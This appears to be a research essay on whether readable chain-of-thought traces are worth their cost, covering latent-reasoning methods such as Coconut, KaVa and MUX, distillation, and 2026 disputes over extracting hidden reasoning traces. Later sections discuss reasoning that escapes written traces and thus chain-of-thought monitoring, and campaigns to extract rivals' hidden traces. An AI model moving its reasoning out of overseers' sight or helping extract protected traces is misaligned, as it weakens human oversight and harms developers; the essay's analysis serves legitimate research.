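Jose tested whether QwQ uses its illegible text. He cut each trace at the point where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%, and Jose concluded that the missing text had helped.

This test also removes any useful reasoning that comes after the cut. In the invented trace "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1, lantern lantern, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so 85", cutting before the first "lantern" removes the sum for the tens column as well as two meaningless words. The model's accuracy might fall even if "lantern" did nothing. Jose repeated the test with shorter passages and got similar results, but the problem remains because everything after the cut still disappears.

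Deleting only the nonsense would be better, but even capable models struggle to tell which words in a garbled passage matter. The edited trace would also look unlike anything the model normally writes, and that alone could lower its accuracy. A developer could get around this by fine-tuning the model on the cleaned traces before testing it. One critic, who had not run this experiment, predicted with 90% confidence that performance would then drop by no more than 3%. Jose, who had not run it either, expected a larger drop for models whose traces are at least as strange as those of OpenAI's o3.

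To tell what a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable, though, we need to compare illegible reasoning with clear reasoning. A garbled passage may help a model more than no text at all and still help less than a clear explanation. Jose came closer to testing this by having QwQ answer each question 100 times and checking whether its less legible attempts were more often right. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero (0.06). *What counts as illegible reasoning?* found that when QwQ was given complete traces to answer from, less legible ones led to more right answers, but the difference disappeared after accounting for length.

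Neither result suggests that QwQ has found a private language that works better than English. If legible and illegible attempts are about equally accurate, a developer could train on the legible ones and lose little accuracy. That is a prediction, because rewarding legibility for a long time might change how the model reasons as well as how it writes.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL makes traces illegible by default. The strongest example of illegibility is o3, which repeats words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that make little sense to outsiders. Some researchers think outcome-based RL changes the meaning of words unless developers intervene. Others point out that many models trained with extensive RL write much more clearly, and think o3's strangeness came from the details of its training. The dispute is hard to settle because companies rarely publish what they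 do to their models' traces. When a commercial model writes clearly, outsiders can't tell whether its reasoning stayed clear on its own or the developer made trade-offs to keep it clear.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Researchers have found a much larger drop in accuracy when they train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues called this the legibility tax in 2024. Their model solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to give correct answers.

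*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models. Kim and Lee first trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to get as many right answers as possible. They then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to judge whether a solution was right. The translator had to preserve the solver's answer half of the time and argue convincingly for a wrong answer the other half, which made the verifier harder to fool.

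The solver reached 57.0% accuracy, and translating its solutions lowered this only to 56.9%. A single model that had to be both right and checkable reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that part of this gap arose because the single model could not reason privately first, so it had to work out the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text. A reasoning model can work out the answer in its trace and persuade the verifier in its final answer, so these figures probably overstate how much accuracy it would lose by making its final answer clear. They may be a better warning about what happens when a developer puts heavy pressure on the trace itself.

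A translator suits a developer who wants readable training data, and DeepSeek did something similar when it rewrote R1-Zero's traces. A translator is less suitable for someone who wants to know how the solver reached its answer, because the training checks only that the two answers match. The experiment also used small models, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to follow.

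### What newer models show

Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied several newer open models and found that more accurate models tend to write traces that are slightly less helpful to weak models, even after accounting for length. The larger GPT-OSS model was more accurate than the smaller one, but its natural mistakes were harder for a weak model to catch.

A model can be accurate and also write helpful traces. Of the 12 models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the most helpful traces and was the third most accurate. Its traces were long and repetitive, as were R1's and QwQ's. The three models averaged between about 3,800 and 4,800 tokens per trace, compared with under 700 for one of Google's Gemma models. One drawback of helpful traces may therefore be the extra computation needed each time the model answers a question.

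We can't tell from differences between companies' models how much accuracy any one company gave up for legibility. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists because developers haven't tried to optimise for both. They found that among correct traces, three reward models, which developers use to score responses during training, showed almost no preference for the helpful ones. Developers who rely on such scores therefore have little reason to expect training to improve legibility.

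### Can we subtract the cost from the gain?

To calculate a surplus, we would need three versions of the same model. Let $U$ be the score of a model trained without regard for readability. Let $R$ be its score when the developer keeps the traces readable but does not edit them, and $E$ its score when the developer also uses that readability to improve the training data. Then

$$\text{surplus} = \underbrace{(E - R)}_{\text{gain from editing}} - \underbrace{(U - R)}_{\text{cost of readability}} = E - U$$

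If $U$ is 70%, $R$ is 68% and $E$ is 73%, readability costs 2 points, editing gains 5, and the surplus is 3 points.

R1-Zero resembles the model behind $U$, and the finished R1 resembles the one behind $E$. R1 scored 15.9 points higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench and 9.3 points lower on CNMO. But these differences also include the effects of everything else DeepSeek changed, and the company published no score for $R$.

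Combining results from different studies doesn't solve the problem. REDIST's rewriting step raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on questions about documents by 3 to 11 points, while DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on code. The first result comes from SFT and the second from RL, on different tasks, and neither intervention replaced an illegible way of reasoning that worked better.

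The published figures are therefore not enough to calculate a net gain. The available evidence suggests that keeping traces readable reduces performance only slightly when the model reasons in a language it has practised and the developer enforces readability during training. A modest gain from editing could outweigh that loss. Answering the question for large models would require training all three versions from one base, with the same questions, token limits and total computing budget, including the computation spent on editing. The developer would also have to count the annotators' wages.

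## Would reasoning in vectors forfeit the benefit?

A student can train on a garbled trace because the trace still consists of tokens, but latent reasoning leaves no tokens to train on. Latent reasoning is therefore the hardest test of the surplus argument's fifth claim, that opaque reasoning would lose the benefit of traces as training data.

### How Coconut replaces words with vectors

Hao and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in December 2024. Instead of picking a token from its last vector, the model feeds the vector itself back in as its next input. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, write the loop as

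$$z_k = H_\theta(I^{(k-1)}), \qquad I^{(k)} = I^{(k-1)} \oplus z_k$$

Here $I^{(0)}$ is the question, $H_\theta$ gives the final layer's vector at the last position, and $\oplus$ appends that vector to the input. After a fixed number of steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and answers.

A model pretrained on text has never received its own final vectors as input, so it must learn to use them. Coconut teaches this by starting from a readable trace and replacing its steps one at a time. For 47 + 38, training would go through these stages:

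| Stage | What stands between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1." "4 + 3 + 1 = 8." |
| 1 | One vector, then "4 + 3 + 1 = 8." |
| 2 | Two vectors |

At stage $i$, training raises the probability of the right answer given the question, $i$ vectors and the remaining written steps. The finished model writes no reasoning, but it learned to reason in vectors with the help of someone's written steps.

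The main attraction of reasoning in vectors is speed, since a handful of vectors can replace dozens or hundreds of tokens. A vector also isn't limited to one word, so it may be able to represent several possible next steps at once. Yerram and colleagues note that methods that reason in vectors already beat written reasoning on some structured graph-search puzzles.

### Why vectors are hard to reuse

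DeepSeek trained students from two model families on the same 800,000 samples. It could not have done this with R1's internal vectors, partly because they contain 7,168 numbers each, while those of its 32-billion-parameter student contain 5,120.

Even two models of the same width would usually store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose that a layer multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix $W$. If we replace $h$ with $Bh$, for any invertible matrix $B$, and replace $W$ with $WB^{-1}$, the result is the same:

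$$(WB^{-1})(Bh) = Wh$$

Two models can therefore compute the same thing while one represents "carry 1" as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Other parts of a real network restrict the choice of $B$ but leave a lot of freedom. A model's coordinates depend partly on its random starting parameters, so a second model given the vector (1, 0) would probably misread it.

A vector is also hard for a person to check or edit. In their survey of the field, *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the individual numbers in such a vector have no straightforward meaning for people. An editor who finds "7 + 8 = 14" in a written trace can change one token, but in a vector the mistake may be spread over thousands of numbers that also encode other things.

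Vectors would also take up much more storage than text, though this is a smaller problem. At 16 bits per number, one of R1's vectors takes up about 14 kilobytes. An average trace in DeepSeek's set is several pages long, with 5,355 tokens. At 17 bits per token, the whole trace takes up about 11 kilobytes, less than a single vector.

A developer can still check a latent model's final answers and discard the wrong ones, but a different student model can then copy only the answers.

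### How KaVa turns a readable trace into a target for vectors

Training latent models themselves poses a similar problem because nobody knows what a good intermediate vector looks like. Most methods solve it by deriving targets from readable text.

CODI, a method Shen and colleagues published in 2025, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher reads a full written trace before the answer, while the student produces a few vectors in place of the trace. Training pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's state at the same point. Because both roles use the same model, their internal states share the same coordinates.

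CODI compares the two only at that one position. Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, added a target for each latent step. They divide a training example into a question $Q$, a trace $C$ and an answer $A$, and write $Z$ for the vectors that replace the trace. KaVa's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KaVa}} = -\frac{1}{N_A}\log p(A \mid Z, Q) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_A+N_C}\log p(A, C \mid Q) \;+\; \alpha_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CODI}} \;+\; \alpha_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{KV}}$$

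$N_A$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the trace, and the two $\alpha$ values are the weights on the last two terms.

The first term trains the student to give the right answer after its own vectors. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the written trace and the answer, averaged over their tokens, which keeps the model competent in its role as teacher. The third is CODI's comparison just before the answer:

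$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CODI}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\,\text{sg}[h_t^l] - h_s^l\,\right|$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $h_t^l$ and $h_s^l$ are the teacher's and student's vectors in layer $l$. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the teacher's vector as fixed and adjusts only the student's.

KaVa introduces the fourth term, which uses the key-value (KV) cache. For every token in its context, a model stores a key vector and a value vector in each attention head. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. The cache therefore holds a detailed record of the information the model extracted from a written trace.

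The teacher's cache has an entry for every token of the trace, perhaps 70 of them, while the student produces only 24 vectors. KaVa shortens the teacher's cache by scoring each entry on how much attention the answer tokens pay to it and on how far it duplicates other entries. It keeps the best $M = 24$, giving shortened keys $\widetilde{K}_t$ and values $\widetilde{V}_t$, and compares them with the student's:

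$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KV}} = \frac{1}{2M}\left(\left\|\text{sg}[\widetilde{K}_t] - K_s\right\|_p^p + \left\|\text{sg}[\widetilde{V}_t] - V_s\right\|_p^p\right)$$

With $p = 1$, this adds up the absolute differences. Suppose there are two entries whose keys and values are single numbers. If the teacher's keys are 0.9 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.5 and 0.3, the keys differ by 0.6 in total. If the values differ by another 0.2, the loss is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2.

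KaVa selects entries separately for each layer and head, so one head may keep the entry for "15" and another the entry for "carry". The resulting target no longer corresponds to any particular words, so nobody could read it, but it is still derived from a readable trace. Without that trace, $C$, the second term loses most of its content, and the third and fourth have no teacher to match. Only $-\log p(A \mid Z, Q)$ remains, so the model trains on answers alone.

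GPT-4 wrote the traces that Kuzina and colleagues used to train small Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4's vectors would have been of no use to these models even if OpenAI had released them, but its sentences and equations worked for both families. The reasoning passed from one developer's model to another's as text, and the second model then turned it into vectors.

### How well do vectors work on school mathematics?

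KaVa's main test was the school mathematics set GSM8K. The researchers trained on about 385,000 similar problems, with traces that contained either equations alone or full sentences. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved:

| Model | Trace style | Answers alone | KaVa | Written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Equations | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Equations | 30.9 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
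| Llama-3.2-3B | Equations | 41.7 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Sentences | 31.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sentences | 33.1 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sentences | 41.7 | 60.0 | 68.4 |

In five of the six rows, KaVa achieved between 69% and 83% of the improvement that written traces gave over answers alone. In the sixth, it beat written traces by 2.5 points. Coconut did much worse when the traces were in sentences. Its score with the 1-billion-parameter Llama fell from 45.3% to 27.2%, below that of the model trained on answers alone.

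*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) reported stronger results with a simpler target. The method divides a written trace into short spans and trains each vector to represent one span. For "7 + 8 = 15", the first token gets the largest weight and each later token gets 90% of the weight before it. Scaled to add up to 1, the target weights are 0.244 for "7", 0.220 for "+", 0.198 for "8", 0.178 for "=" and 0.160 for "15". The model passes its vector through the layer that normally predicts tokens, and training brings the result closer to these proportions.

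The declining weights preserve the order of the tokens. In "3 + 3 = 6", the "3" receives 0.244 + 0.198 = 0.442, and no other choice of positions gives the same sum. So someone with the exact target and the length of the span could, in principle, recover the original text. With equal weights, they could tell that "3" appeared twice but not where.

MUX was the most accurate latent method in all 32 of the researchers' mathematics comparisons and beat training on written traces in 15 of them. These are the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on equation-only traces. SVAMP and MultiArith are separate collections of arithmetic problems, and GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K's test questions with larger numbers.

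| Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 39.5 | 55.3 | 9.8 | 88.0 |
| CODI | 61.1 | 78.1 | 15.5 | 99.5 |
| MUX | 68.1 | 80.1 | 17.1 | 100.0 |
| Written traces | 71.7 | 73.1 | 16.5 | 98.3 |

With six vectors, the model scored within 4 points of the written-trace model on GSM8K and beat it on the other three tests. But these are single training runs, and the written-trace model scored barely higher on GSM8K with 8 billion parameters than with 3 billion (71.7% against 71.5%). The written traces were bare equations, which may not make full use of the larger model. If so, they were a weak baseline.

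Vectors had a clearer advantage in search. In one task, the model must find the smallest non-negative total it can make by adding or subtracting each number in a list. For 2, 5 and 4, the answer is 1, from 2 − 5 + 4. MUX trains each vector to represent all the partial totals reachable so far. It solved 99.6% of these problems, compared with 84.6% for written reasoning, so a developer who insisted on written traces for this kind of task would lose accuracy.

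### What happens with longer reasoning?

School mathematics problems make latent methods look better at reasoning than they are. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the problems in a popular training set of 385,000 reduce to only 100 structures, so a model can learn to recognise the structure and fill in the numbers. When they held some structures out of training, the latent method CODI solved only 27% of the unfamiliar three-step problems and 14% of the unfamiliar four-step ones.

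They also developed C-MTP, in which each vector is the average of the vectors for a few consecutive tokens. The model learns to predict the tokens that make up the next average, so training can process the whole trace in parallel instead of producing one vector after another. On equation-only traces, C-MTP and CODI performed about equally well.

The harder test, published in July 2026, used competition problems from MATH. Each model wrote its own traces, the researchers kept the correct ones, and new copies of the model trained on them as text or as vectors. The traces were several hundred tokens long, while the equation-only traces have about 25. The scores are in percent:

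| Model | Before training | Written traces | CODI, 10 vectors | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.0 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.5 | 52.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

Training on written traces left both models' accuracy about the same, but training them to reason in vectors reduced it by more than half. Having too few vectors doesn't seem to fully explain the drop, since CODI did slightly worse with 20 vectors than with 10, and C-MTP produced an average of 272 vectors per problem with the Qwen model. Yerram and colleagues found that C-MTP usually got the ordinary words right but dropped signs or wrote wrong numbers, then continued reasoning from the mistake.

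This is a serious warning against extrapolating from GSM8K, but it covers two small models and two methods. Yerram and colleagues didn't run KaVa or MUX on MATH, and the KaVa results suggest that richer targets help with wordier traces. Nobody has publicly shown that latent reasoning can match written reasoning as long as R1's, which runs to thousands of tokens per problem.

RL is a further difficulty because it needs varied attempts at a question, and Coconut and CODI compute their vectors without any random choice. If such a model makes 16 attempts, they all share the same reasoning and differ only in how the answer is worded. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training a model to generate a new set of vectors from random noise on each attempt, with several correct written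 traces for each question as training targets.

They tested the method, RDD, on GPT-2, an old model with about 0.1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 512 attempts:

| Method | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 512 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written traces | 47.5 | 89.5 | 2.8 | 43.5 |
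| CODI | 37.9 | 76.3 | 2.5 | 30.7 |
| MUX | 43.4 | 78.3 | 2.2 | 38.0 |
| RDD | 40.5 | 78.6 | 1.5 | 43.4 |

On MATH-500, RDD matched written traces when allowed 512 attempts per problem, but not when allowed only one. GPT-2 is so weak on these problems that many of its successes may be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from additional correct traces for the same question. That would remove one of the easiest ways to improve a training set, one the OpenThoughts recipe relies on with its 16 answers per question.

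### What could take the place of written traces?

If developers stopped producing written traces, they would need another way to teach a latent model what to do between the question and the answer. In a small test of this in the MUX experiments, Suleymanzade and colleagues varied how many of the six vectors had a span of text as a target. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 48.2% when all six had text targets and 32.7% when none did. It scored 30.9% when trained on answers alone, with no vectors, so vectors without text targets added less than two percentage points.

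The most encouraging counterexample comes from agents. Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, had a model complete tasks by searching Wikipedia or calling software tools, with written reasoning before each action. They kept the successful records, deleted the reasoning and put four vectors in its place. The model then learned to reproduce each of its earlier actions, given everything it had seen so far and its vectors for that turn. The loss is the negative logarithm of the action's probability, plus a similar term for a marker that announces latent reasoning. Nothing in the loss says what the vectors should contain. A second stage used RL to teach the model when to reason in vectors and when to write. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

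| Task and model | Written reasoning | Vectors at every turn | Mixture after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B | 38.2 (154) | 37.3 (94) | 38.4 (120) |
| Search, 7B | 42.7 (236) | 40.5 (112) | 41.7 (133) |
| Tool use, 4B | 86.1 (760) | 88.8 (87) | 89.2 (117) |

The vectors did almost as well as text in search and better in tool use, although the first stage used none of the written reasoning as a target. A list of actions is ordinary text, so a developer could also use it to train a different model.

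There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The model that found the successful actions was reasoning in text. A method that only shortened the written reasoning also improved tool use, to 88.4%, so the original model was probably writing too much. Accuracy in tool use was already 87.4% with a single vector per turn, and Jung and colleagues don't report a version with no vectors, so it isn't clear how much of the reasoning happened in the vectors. The researchers also left out mathematics and programming, where they expect extra written reasoning to help more.

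After RL, the model reasoned in text rather than vectors most often on the first turn, when it had to plan, and on harder questions. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, reasoning only in vectors had lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.8% to 34.4%. After RL, the model used text for 41% of its turns on Bamboogle, and its score recovered to 38.4%.

### The case that little would be lost

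A defender of latent reasoning can argue that copying traces is only one way to pass skills from one model to another. The alternatives have different requirements:

| Method | Shared vocabulary? | Access to the teacher's weights? | Written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | No | No | No |
| Matching output probabilities | Yes, or an approximate mapping | Yes, or a service that returns the probabilities | Yes, if the student is to learn the steps, but it needn't be readable |
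| On-policy distillation | Yes, or an approximate mapping | Yes, or a service that scores a given text | Yes, written by the student, but it needn't be readable |
| Transferring internal states | No | Yes, and to the student's | No, but it needs shared texts to align the models |
| Decoding states into text | No | Yes | Yes, readable examples to train the decoder |

**Training on answers** is the simplest option and works for any pair of models. The answer can include a full worked solution, which a latent teacher can write after it has finished reasoning, just as DeepSeek's V3 wrote one from each of R1-Zero's traces. Students in the compression experiments got most of the benefit of full traces from a few short paragraphs, so a latent teacher that explains its answers well might be nearly as useful as one that writes out all its reasoning. However, the explanation would leave out the failed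 attempts and corrections, and it might describe a different method from the one the teacher used.

**Matching output probabilities** gives the student more information about each token. After "7 + 8 =", ordinary SFT shows only that the next token was "15". The teacher's probabilities also show how confident it was and which other tokens it considered. The student minimises

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

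where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ are from the teacher's, $\pi_T$. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* describes SFT on a teacher's text as an approximation of this approach, and warns that the sampled texts often miss part of what the teacher could have written.

The extra information let Mistral fix its smallest reasoning model, and it helped small students most on solutions they found hard to continue. But a latent teacher has probabilities only for the tokens it writes. In the example of 47 + 38, a teacher with a written trace provides 21 sets of probabilities, while a latent one provides a single set, for "85". That set gives the student more information than the answer alone, but none about carrying.

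**On-policy distillation** is the most promising of these methods, because the student supplies the text. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher reads it and calculates how probable each of the student's tokens would have been. Training then minimises the average of

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

over the student's attempts. Suppose the student writes "7 + 8 = 14", having given "14" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The difference between the logarithms is about 5.7, so training strongly discourages that token. The tokens before it, on which the two models agree, hardly change. RL would have given the whole attempt one reward, without showing where it went wrong. The student also learns to deal with its own mistakes, which a teacher's traces may never contain.

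A teacher that normally reasons in vectors can still assign probabilities to written steps, since it began as a language model. But those probabilities may reflect how such text usually continues rather than the teacher's own reasoning. A developer could let the teacher reason in vectors before it scores the student's text. An opaque teacher might then train a student that reasons readably, which would be a good answer to the fifth claim. None of the latent-reasoning studies above tried this, and it could fail if the teacher's vector reasoning has little effect on how it scores the student's steps.

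**Transferring internal states** means translating one model's coordinates into another's. A developer could run both models on the same texts, collect their vectors at matching points and fit a matrix $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\| P\,h_T(i) - h_S(i) \big\|^2$$

For R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student, $P$ would contain about 37 million numbers, a tiny fraction of either model's size. Translated vectors could then serve as training targets, much as the shortened cache does in KaVa. Yu, Chen and colleagues list several systems in which AI agents already communicate through internal states instead of text. But a translation fitted on ordinary text may not work for vectors that occur only during latent reasoning, which are the ones the method most needs to translate.

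Transfer should be easier between successive versions of one model, which start with the same width and similar coordinates. A company that trains each new version from the last might therefore lose little by switching to reasoning in vectors. Other developers would lose much more, because they have neither the teacher's weights nor a model that shares its coordinates.

**Decoding the vectors into text** would bring back the readable trace. SIM-CoT, a 2026 extension of Coconut and CODI, trains a second model to write out each reasoning step from the vector that replaced it. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a small network to recover spans of text from MUX's targets, with good accuracy. If a developer can turn vectors into sentences, people can check and edit those sentences, and any student model can train on them.

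The researchers could train these decoders on text because they knew which written step each vector was supposed to represent. If RL changed the vectors for long enough, or if a model learned latent reasoning without any written steps, there would be no correct translation to train on. A decoder might then produce plausible sentences that have little to do with the vectors. These sentences could still be good training data, since students can learn from inaccurate traces, but a developer could no longer use them to find where the teacher went wrong.

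Together, these alternatives considerably weaken the fifth claim for a developer who owns the teacher. Such a developer can also keep a text mode. In CODI, KaVa and the agent experiment, the same model can reason in text or vectors, so it could answer users in vectors and write traces when its developer needs data. This works only while the text mode remains about as capable as the latent one. If latent reasoning became much better, the text mode could not produce the latent mode's best solutions.

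### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Developers may lose part of the trace even without adopting any of these methods, because a model can do some of its reasoning within its layers before it produces each token. Better models can do more reasoning this way.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured this in three of DeepSeek's distilled students. They cut each trace off at various points, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether the right answer had already appeared in the text. Their latent reasoning score is

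$$\text{LRS}_k = \int_0^1 a_k(r)\,\big(1 - g_k(r)\big)\,dr$$

where $r$ is the share of the trace that the model can see, $a_k(r)$ is its accuracy within $k$ attempts, and $g_k(r)$ is the share of correct cases in which the answer was already visible. A model that is right 60% of the time at every point, with the answer visible in half of those cases, scores 0.3.

On school mathematics in English, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.38 and the 32-billion-parameter student 0.53, but on AIME problems they scored only 0.03 and 0.06. Both models had often reached the answer to an easy problem well before writing it, though memorisation may explain some of these cases. Their traces on easy problems may therefore contain a good deal of padding, but their traces on hard problems still record steps they needed to write out.

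*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that models are better at reasoning without a written trace when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. The purpose of pretraining is to improve this prediction, so ordinary progress lets models skip more written steps.

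Some design changes have the same effect. In GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer returns to an earlier one before the model writes a token. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model that uses its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were alarmed because some of such a model's reasoning steps never appear as text.

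Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a written trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 30% of such tasks, for example, Astra would solve 79%. Astra can often answer fairly easy problems directly, and it writes shorter traces on harder ones than earlier models did. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied to critics that information in Astra passes through at most about twice as many steps per token as in GPT-4. Astra's design is therefore still far from Coconut, where the chain of vectors can grow with every step, but developers could loop the layers many more times.

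A trace with fewer steps gives a student less to copy. For example, a strong model might write "47 + 38 = 85" in the middle of a longer solution. That line doesn't show the carry to a student that cannot yet add two-digit numbers. Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate teachers wrote traces that were slightly less useful to weak models, which may be an early sign of this.

How much the student loses depends on how much weaker it is than its teacher. Base models improve every year, and a student that can skip the same step as its teacher doesn't need to see it written out. The loss mainly affects developers who want to train a small model from a very strong one, as DeepSeek did with its 1.5-billion-parameter student. They may be able to ask the teacher for more detail or have another model fill in the gaps, which is easier with a sparse written trace than with a row of vectors. On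 the hardest problems, though, there may be no other model available that can supply the missing steps.

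## If readable traces are so useful, why do developers hide them?

Traces that can teach a developer's next model can also teach a competitor's, so developers have a reason to withhold them from customers, some of whom may be building rival models. DeepSeek needed only text to teach models from Alibaba and Meta to reason, and any company with the same text could have done the same.

Hiding traces need not make them less useful to the developer, whose staff can still read, filter and rewrite the originals while customers see only a summary. If readable traces do bring a capability surplus, hiding them mostly affects who gets it. The developer also has an advantage over anyone who copies its text. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that distillation within a company can use the teacher's output probabilities and internal activations,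 while outsiders often have only its outputs. One example of distillation within a company is Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*.

### Who shows raw traces in 2026?

The main commercial services withhold their models' reasoning traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and reports that such services typically return a final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the median summary was about 592 tokens, and the hidden trace was typically about four times as long. OpenAI bills customers for the hidden tokens.

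Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot withhold traces in this way, because whoever runs the model sees every token it generates. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all release open-weight models. OpenAI has also released one, gpt-oss, so whether it hides traces depends on the product. Researchers could assemble public collections of traces from Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 because those models are open-weight.

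A common explanation is that developers fear copying. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target because they show how a model reaches its output, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic hides Claude's traces to stop others from training on them. Another reason, according to OpenAI, is that a rival could train on extracted reasoning without preserving the safeguards that OpenAI applies to what users see. Zhang and colleagues note that traces may also reveal confidential instructions, safety policies or private information. Some of these concerns would remain even if traces were useless for training, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that traces are valuable training data.

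Users lose something in either case. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that a brief summary leaves out intermediate steps that people could use to follow, check and learn from the solution.

### The accusations against Moonshot and others

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax and says Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

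Much of the alleged activity did not depend on traces. According to Just Security, DeepSeek in effect used Claude as a reward model during RL, while Moonshot and MiniMax also sought examples of tool use. Scores and records of actions can be useful for training even if the teacher model's reasoning is hidden.

The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for this. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, denied on July 21 that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议：并非蒸馏复刻现有模型*). He credited its performance to original work, including a new training optimiser and changes to how information moves through the network.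 Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, criticised K3's open release but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

Huang's explanation and the accusation could both be partly true, because a company can design an original network and still train it on another model's text. A study published that summer found that K3's output on certain prompts was strikingly similar to hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", The Indian Express reports. Open models from DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines did not show the same similarity to Claude.

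In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly sending Kimi users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's own. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that Anthropic traced nearly 300,000 requests in one case and concluded that Moonshot had trained Kimi on the answers. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi of distilling its models.

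*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI followed on September 30. The company's accusation was specifically about hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said a campaign to extract it began at a low level on July 1 and grew sharply. The company counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and said it had fully disrupted the wider network by July 28. It attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working for the same organisation.

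The two days of heavy activity came after K3's release, so those requests could not have supplied training data for the version that Moonshot launched, though they could have helped with a later model. DeepSeek needed only thousands of examples for R1's cold start, so even a modest share of 16,000 requests might have been valuable if they returned complete traces. We can't tell from OpenAI's count how many did.

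The Indian Express reports that outside researchers have also recovered hidden traces from leading companies' models, and that the companies have changed their services in response. A developer therefore cannot assume that a hidden trace will stay hidden, although the published evidence does not show how much any rival model has gained from recovered traces.

### Is it wrong to learn from a rival's output?

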